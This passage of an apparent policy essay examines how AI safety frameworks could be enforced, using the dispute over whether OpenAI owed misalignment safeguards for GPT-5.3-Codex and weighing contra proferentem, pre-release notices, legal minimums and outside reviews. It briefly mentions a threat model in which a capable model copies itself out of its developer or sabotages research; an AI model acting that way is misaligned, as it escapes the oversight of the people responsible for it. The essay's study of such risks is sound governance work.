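Critics could argue that this advantage was a main purpose, because OpenAI's internal monitoring was not good enough for a Safeguards Report and the company announced its reading only when it needed one. OpenAI could reply that it chose to treat the model as High without definitive evidence, and that a company looking for an advantage could have rated the model lower and avoided the question. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what its staff were thinking. But the official only needs to show that the conclusion is reasonable, and the timing and the unfinished safeguards are probably enough for that.

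It would be much harder to show that OpenAI's reading was abusive. The text next to the list of safeguards mentions long-range autonomy. In the system card, OpenAI explained that strong hacking skills remove one obstacle to a model copying itself out of the company or sabotaging its research, but that the model would also have to be able to act alone for a long time. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the outside summary from 2025, used the word "probably", so at least one careful reader had some doubt before the dispute began. OpenAI also added no artificial step like the circular loans in the Ramsay case.

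However, the list contains no condition about autonomy, and OpenAI could easily have written one. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording was unambiguous.

Under the double reasonableness test, the official has to show that no reasonable person could defend OpenAI's reading. The neighbouring text and the word "probably" make that very difficult, so OpenAI would most likely win on the wording. OpenAI might well lose if the official had to show only that the critics' reading was better.

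OpenAI's position on the facts is weaker, because even on its own reading it needed the safeguards if the model had long-range autonomy. According to the system card, when CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tried the model before release, it kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks and found new results even after "tens of hours of analysis". This looks a lot like long-range work. OpenAI could answer that CAISI's experts were directing the model, and that sustaining a task is different from acting without instructions. There is no agreed test of autonomy, so an advisory panel would have little basis for calling either view unreasonable.

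OpenAI would therefore probably keep its advantage. The British test gives taxpayers the benefit of the doubt partly because they have to follow rules that someone else wrote, sometimes badly. That reason does not apply to OpenAI, which wrote its own list of safeguards.

### Reading unclear words against the developer

Contract law has an old rule for this situation, *contra proferentem*. If a term can reasonably mean two things, a court may choose the meaning that is worse for the party that wrote it. The rule often matters in insurance, where the insurer writes the policy and the customer can only accept or refuse it. If a policy covers "storm damage" without making clear whether that includes a flood after the storm, a court may make the insurer pay for the flood damage.

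*Contra proferentem* would probably reverse the result for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's statement that its wording was ambiguous helps it under the British test, but under this rule OpenAI would come close to conceding the case by saying so, and the safeguards would apply.

The rule suits frameworks because a developer can correct unclear wording much more easily than a taxpayer can. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project made a related point when he told Nolan that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it when necessary, and requires only that the company not break the plan or lie about it.

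One objection is that courts are usually reluctant to punish someone under an unclear rule, but this is weaker when the defendant chose the words and knows how its own staff understood them. A court could also require the safeguard from then on without penalizing an honest reading. California would need new legislation to allow this, because SB 53 provides only a civil penalty when a company breaks its framework. A court might also hesitate to use a contract rule, because the public has no contract with the developer. The legislature could settle this by writing the rule into the act.

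The more serious problem is that if courts read every unclear promise against the developer, lawyers will advise developers to promise less. A sentence such as "we may consult outside experts" is clear but requires nothing. OpenAI's binding framework contains no list like the one in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute for a court to read against the company. *Contra proferentem* would therefore work best if the law also required some minimum content.

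### Publishing a contested reading before release

OpenAI disclosed its reading in the system card it published with the model, by which time critics could only complain. A rule modelled on Britain's early disclosure of tax schemes would make a developer publish any contested reading before acting on it, along with the stricter reading it rejected and its reasons.

A company could avoid this duty by deciding that nobody would contest its reading. American companies seem to have avoided listing doubtful tax positions in a similar way, by lowering the reserves that triggered the duty to list them. A company also can't disclose an ambiguity it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI said it had only "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous.

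The trigger should therefore be something that outsiders can check. When a company says that a model has reached a threshold, it should have to publish a notice if it does not apply a safeguard that its framework lists for that threshold. OpenAI would have had to publish a notice for GPT-5.3-Codex whether or not it thought the wording was clear. The trigger still depends on the company announcing that a model has reached the threshold, so it would not catch a developer that rated its models too low.

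The notice should also come before internal use. The misalignment safeguards in the dispute were for models that OpenAI uses internally, possibly well before their public release. A notice two weeks before release could come after months of exposure to the risks the safeguards were meant to control.

Existing rules come close to requiring this. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise the steps they took to fulfil their frameworks, but they can publish the summary on the day of release. Signatories to the EU Code must finalise their frameworks at least two weeks before putting a model on the market and give the AI Office the text within five business days of finalising it, so the office could have the framework about a week before the release. Neither rule requires a company to say how it has interpreted a disputed clause.

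A notice would take little work to write, and it would rarely reveal a trade secret, because it concerns the meaning of a public document. A waiting period would be more of a burden, because two weeks is a long time when competitors are about to release similar models, although a company could avoid the wait by applying the safeguard. The notice also needs to go to someone who can respond. When HMRC learned of a tax scheme, the government could change the law, but the Attorney General can currently only warn a developer or prepare to sue it.

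### The case for and against fixed minimums

A law could go further and set minimum thresholds and safeguards itself. A developer could then write a stricter framework but not a weaker one, much as the output floor limits what a bank can gain from its own models. These minimums would also apply where a company leaves a promise out of its framework, a gap that a purpose clause and *contra proferentem* can't fill.

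Dean Ball argues that the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to know the best standards, which counts against prescribing them now. According to Gallagher, Ball wants technologists to lead instead. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to the Carnegie report by Singer and colleagues, on which he advised. Singer and colleagues describe a similar dilemma, in which a government that acts too early may entrench bad policies and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm.

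OpenAI's tests of hacking ability show how quickly a fixed standard could go out of date. The company introduced its simulated network attacks in April 2025, overhauled its hacking puzzles that July, and added new network scenarios for system cards in August, November and the following February. A law that required the April tests would have been out of date by the summer.

The tests also distinguish poorly between models. On one benchmark of real software flaws, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 90% of the time and its predecessor 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102. A legal threshold of 88% would have covered one of these very similar models but not the other, and a developer could have looked for ways to fail a few more attempts and stay below it.

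Even a threshold based on a simple count of computing operations can become outdated. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter assumed its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations might soon cover hundreds of models, because training on that scale was becoming common.

Gallagher accepts that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards, but she doesn't think this means the companies should. She points to the independent board that writes American accounting standards, and to Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's proposal for "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. No such body exists for AI yet.

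Ball's argument also applies much more strongly to some minimums than to others. A legislature doesn't need a reliable test of hacking ability to require that:

- a company treats a model as released once the public can use it, whatever the company calls it;
- the framework names at least one specific safeguard for every threshold;
- a named person has the power to stop a release and must give written reasons for allowing one.

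Stelling and colleagues gave most developers low governance scores. This supports starting with governance, because those companies could improve it without any scientific progress. A body able to revise minimum capability thresholds often could set them later. The Code's lead drafters recommended a regular review, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

The EU Code already has a floor of this mixed kind. It requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, which it defines as one that goes "beyond best practice" (quoted in METR, 2025). This standard should rise as the best companies improve. The Code also requires signatories to describe, at a high level, the safeguards they would need at each risk tier, but it lets them define the tiers. In its one binding framework for both California and Europe, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards. If the Commission accepts that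 as a sufficient description, the European floor will be low.

Minimum legal requirements in the United States also face a political obstacle. Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing federal requirements for safety frameworks. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### Outside reviewers

Every remedy discussed so far works better if an outsider decides whether the company has complied. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) examines how independent reviewers could check whether a company follows its own framework. According to the paper, Anthropic and G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to such reviews.

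Homewood and colleagues describe versions of outside review that differ greatly in strength. In the minimal one, an accounting firm looks at documents such as public policies and organisation charts, and the company announces that a review took place. The company doesn't have to delay anything until the result is known. In the most thorough one, accountants and technical experts also interview staff and examine the company's systems every year. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. After either version, the company could truthfully say that it had passed an outside review, so a law that required only "a review" would encourage creative compliance.

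Reviews have drawbacks. A reviewer who learns how a company protects its models could leak the information or have it stolen. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by outside parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Staff may also censor themselves in interviews. Homewood and colleagues think companies can manage much of this with methods from other sensitive industries, such as tracking which files a reviewer opens. They also expect benefits beyond catching violations. Employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and some may tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to their managers.

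The paper mainly considers voluntary reviews, in which the company would normally choose and pay the reviewer. Factories in Gujarat also chose and paid their auditors, who often reported illegal pollution as legal. Assigning reviewers at random would be harder in AI, because few organisations have the expertise and some of them rely on developers for access to models. Paying reviewers from a central fund would be easier. New York already plans to charge large developers for the cost of running the RAISE Act, and lawmakers could fund reviewers the same way.

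Even an honest reviewer may have little to check. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review from an adequacy review, which asks whether the framework is good enough to control the risks. A company with a thin legal framework could easily pass a compliance review. Someone reviewing the GPT-5.3-Codex release for compliance would also have had to choose which reading of the list to apply, and would probably have asked OpenAI what it meant. The reviewer needs a rule for interpreting doubtful wording, such as *contra proferentem*, before the review begins.

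The EU Code requires signatories to assess both questions at least once a year after they put a model on the market, and to record any failure to follow the framework and the reasons for it. But signatories do this assessment themselves. The Code requires outside evaluators for many new models, but they test the model rather than judge whether the company kept its promises.

### How the devices compare

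The table sets each device against the conditions it needs, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Device | What it needs | What exists | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause | A purpose set in advance, and an outsider to apply it | A recital in the EU Code; a general instruction in SB 53; none in the RAISE Act | Worth adding, but weak if the developer interprets it |
| Double reasonableness test | An independent panel with access to internal evidence | Nothing comparable for frameworks | Too generous to a company that wrote the rule |
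| Reading unclear words against the developer | A law telling courts to do so, and promises definite enough to enforce | A rule of contract law | A good fit, but only with minimum content |
| Notice of contested readings | A trigger outsiders can check, and time before the model is in use | Summaries and system cards on the day of release | The cheapest to adopt now |
| Minimum duties and safeguards | An independent body to write and update them; reliable tests for any capability threshold | EU duties that let companies define their own tiers | Set procedural minimums now and capability thresholds later |
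| Outside review | A reviewer the developer does not choose or pay, and a framework worth checking | Voluntary commitments by Anthropic and G42; yearly self-assessments under the EU Code | Promising, but easy to pass while frameworks are thin |
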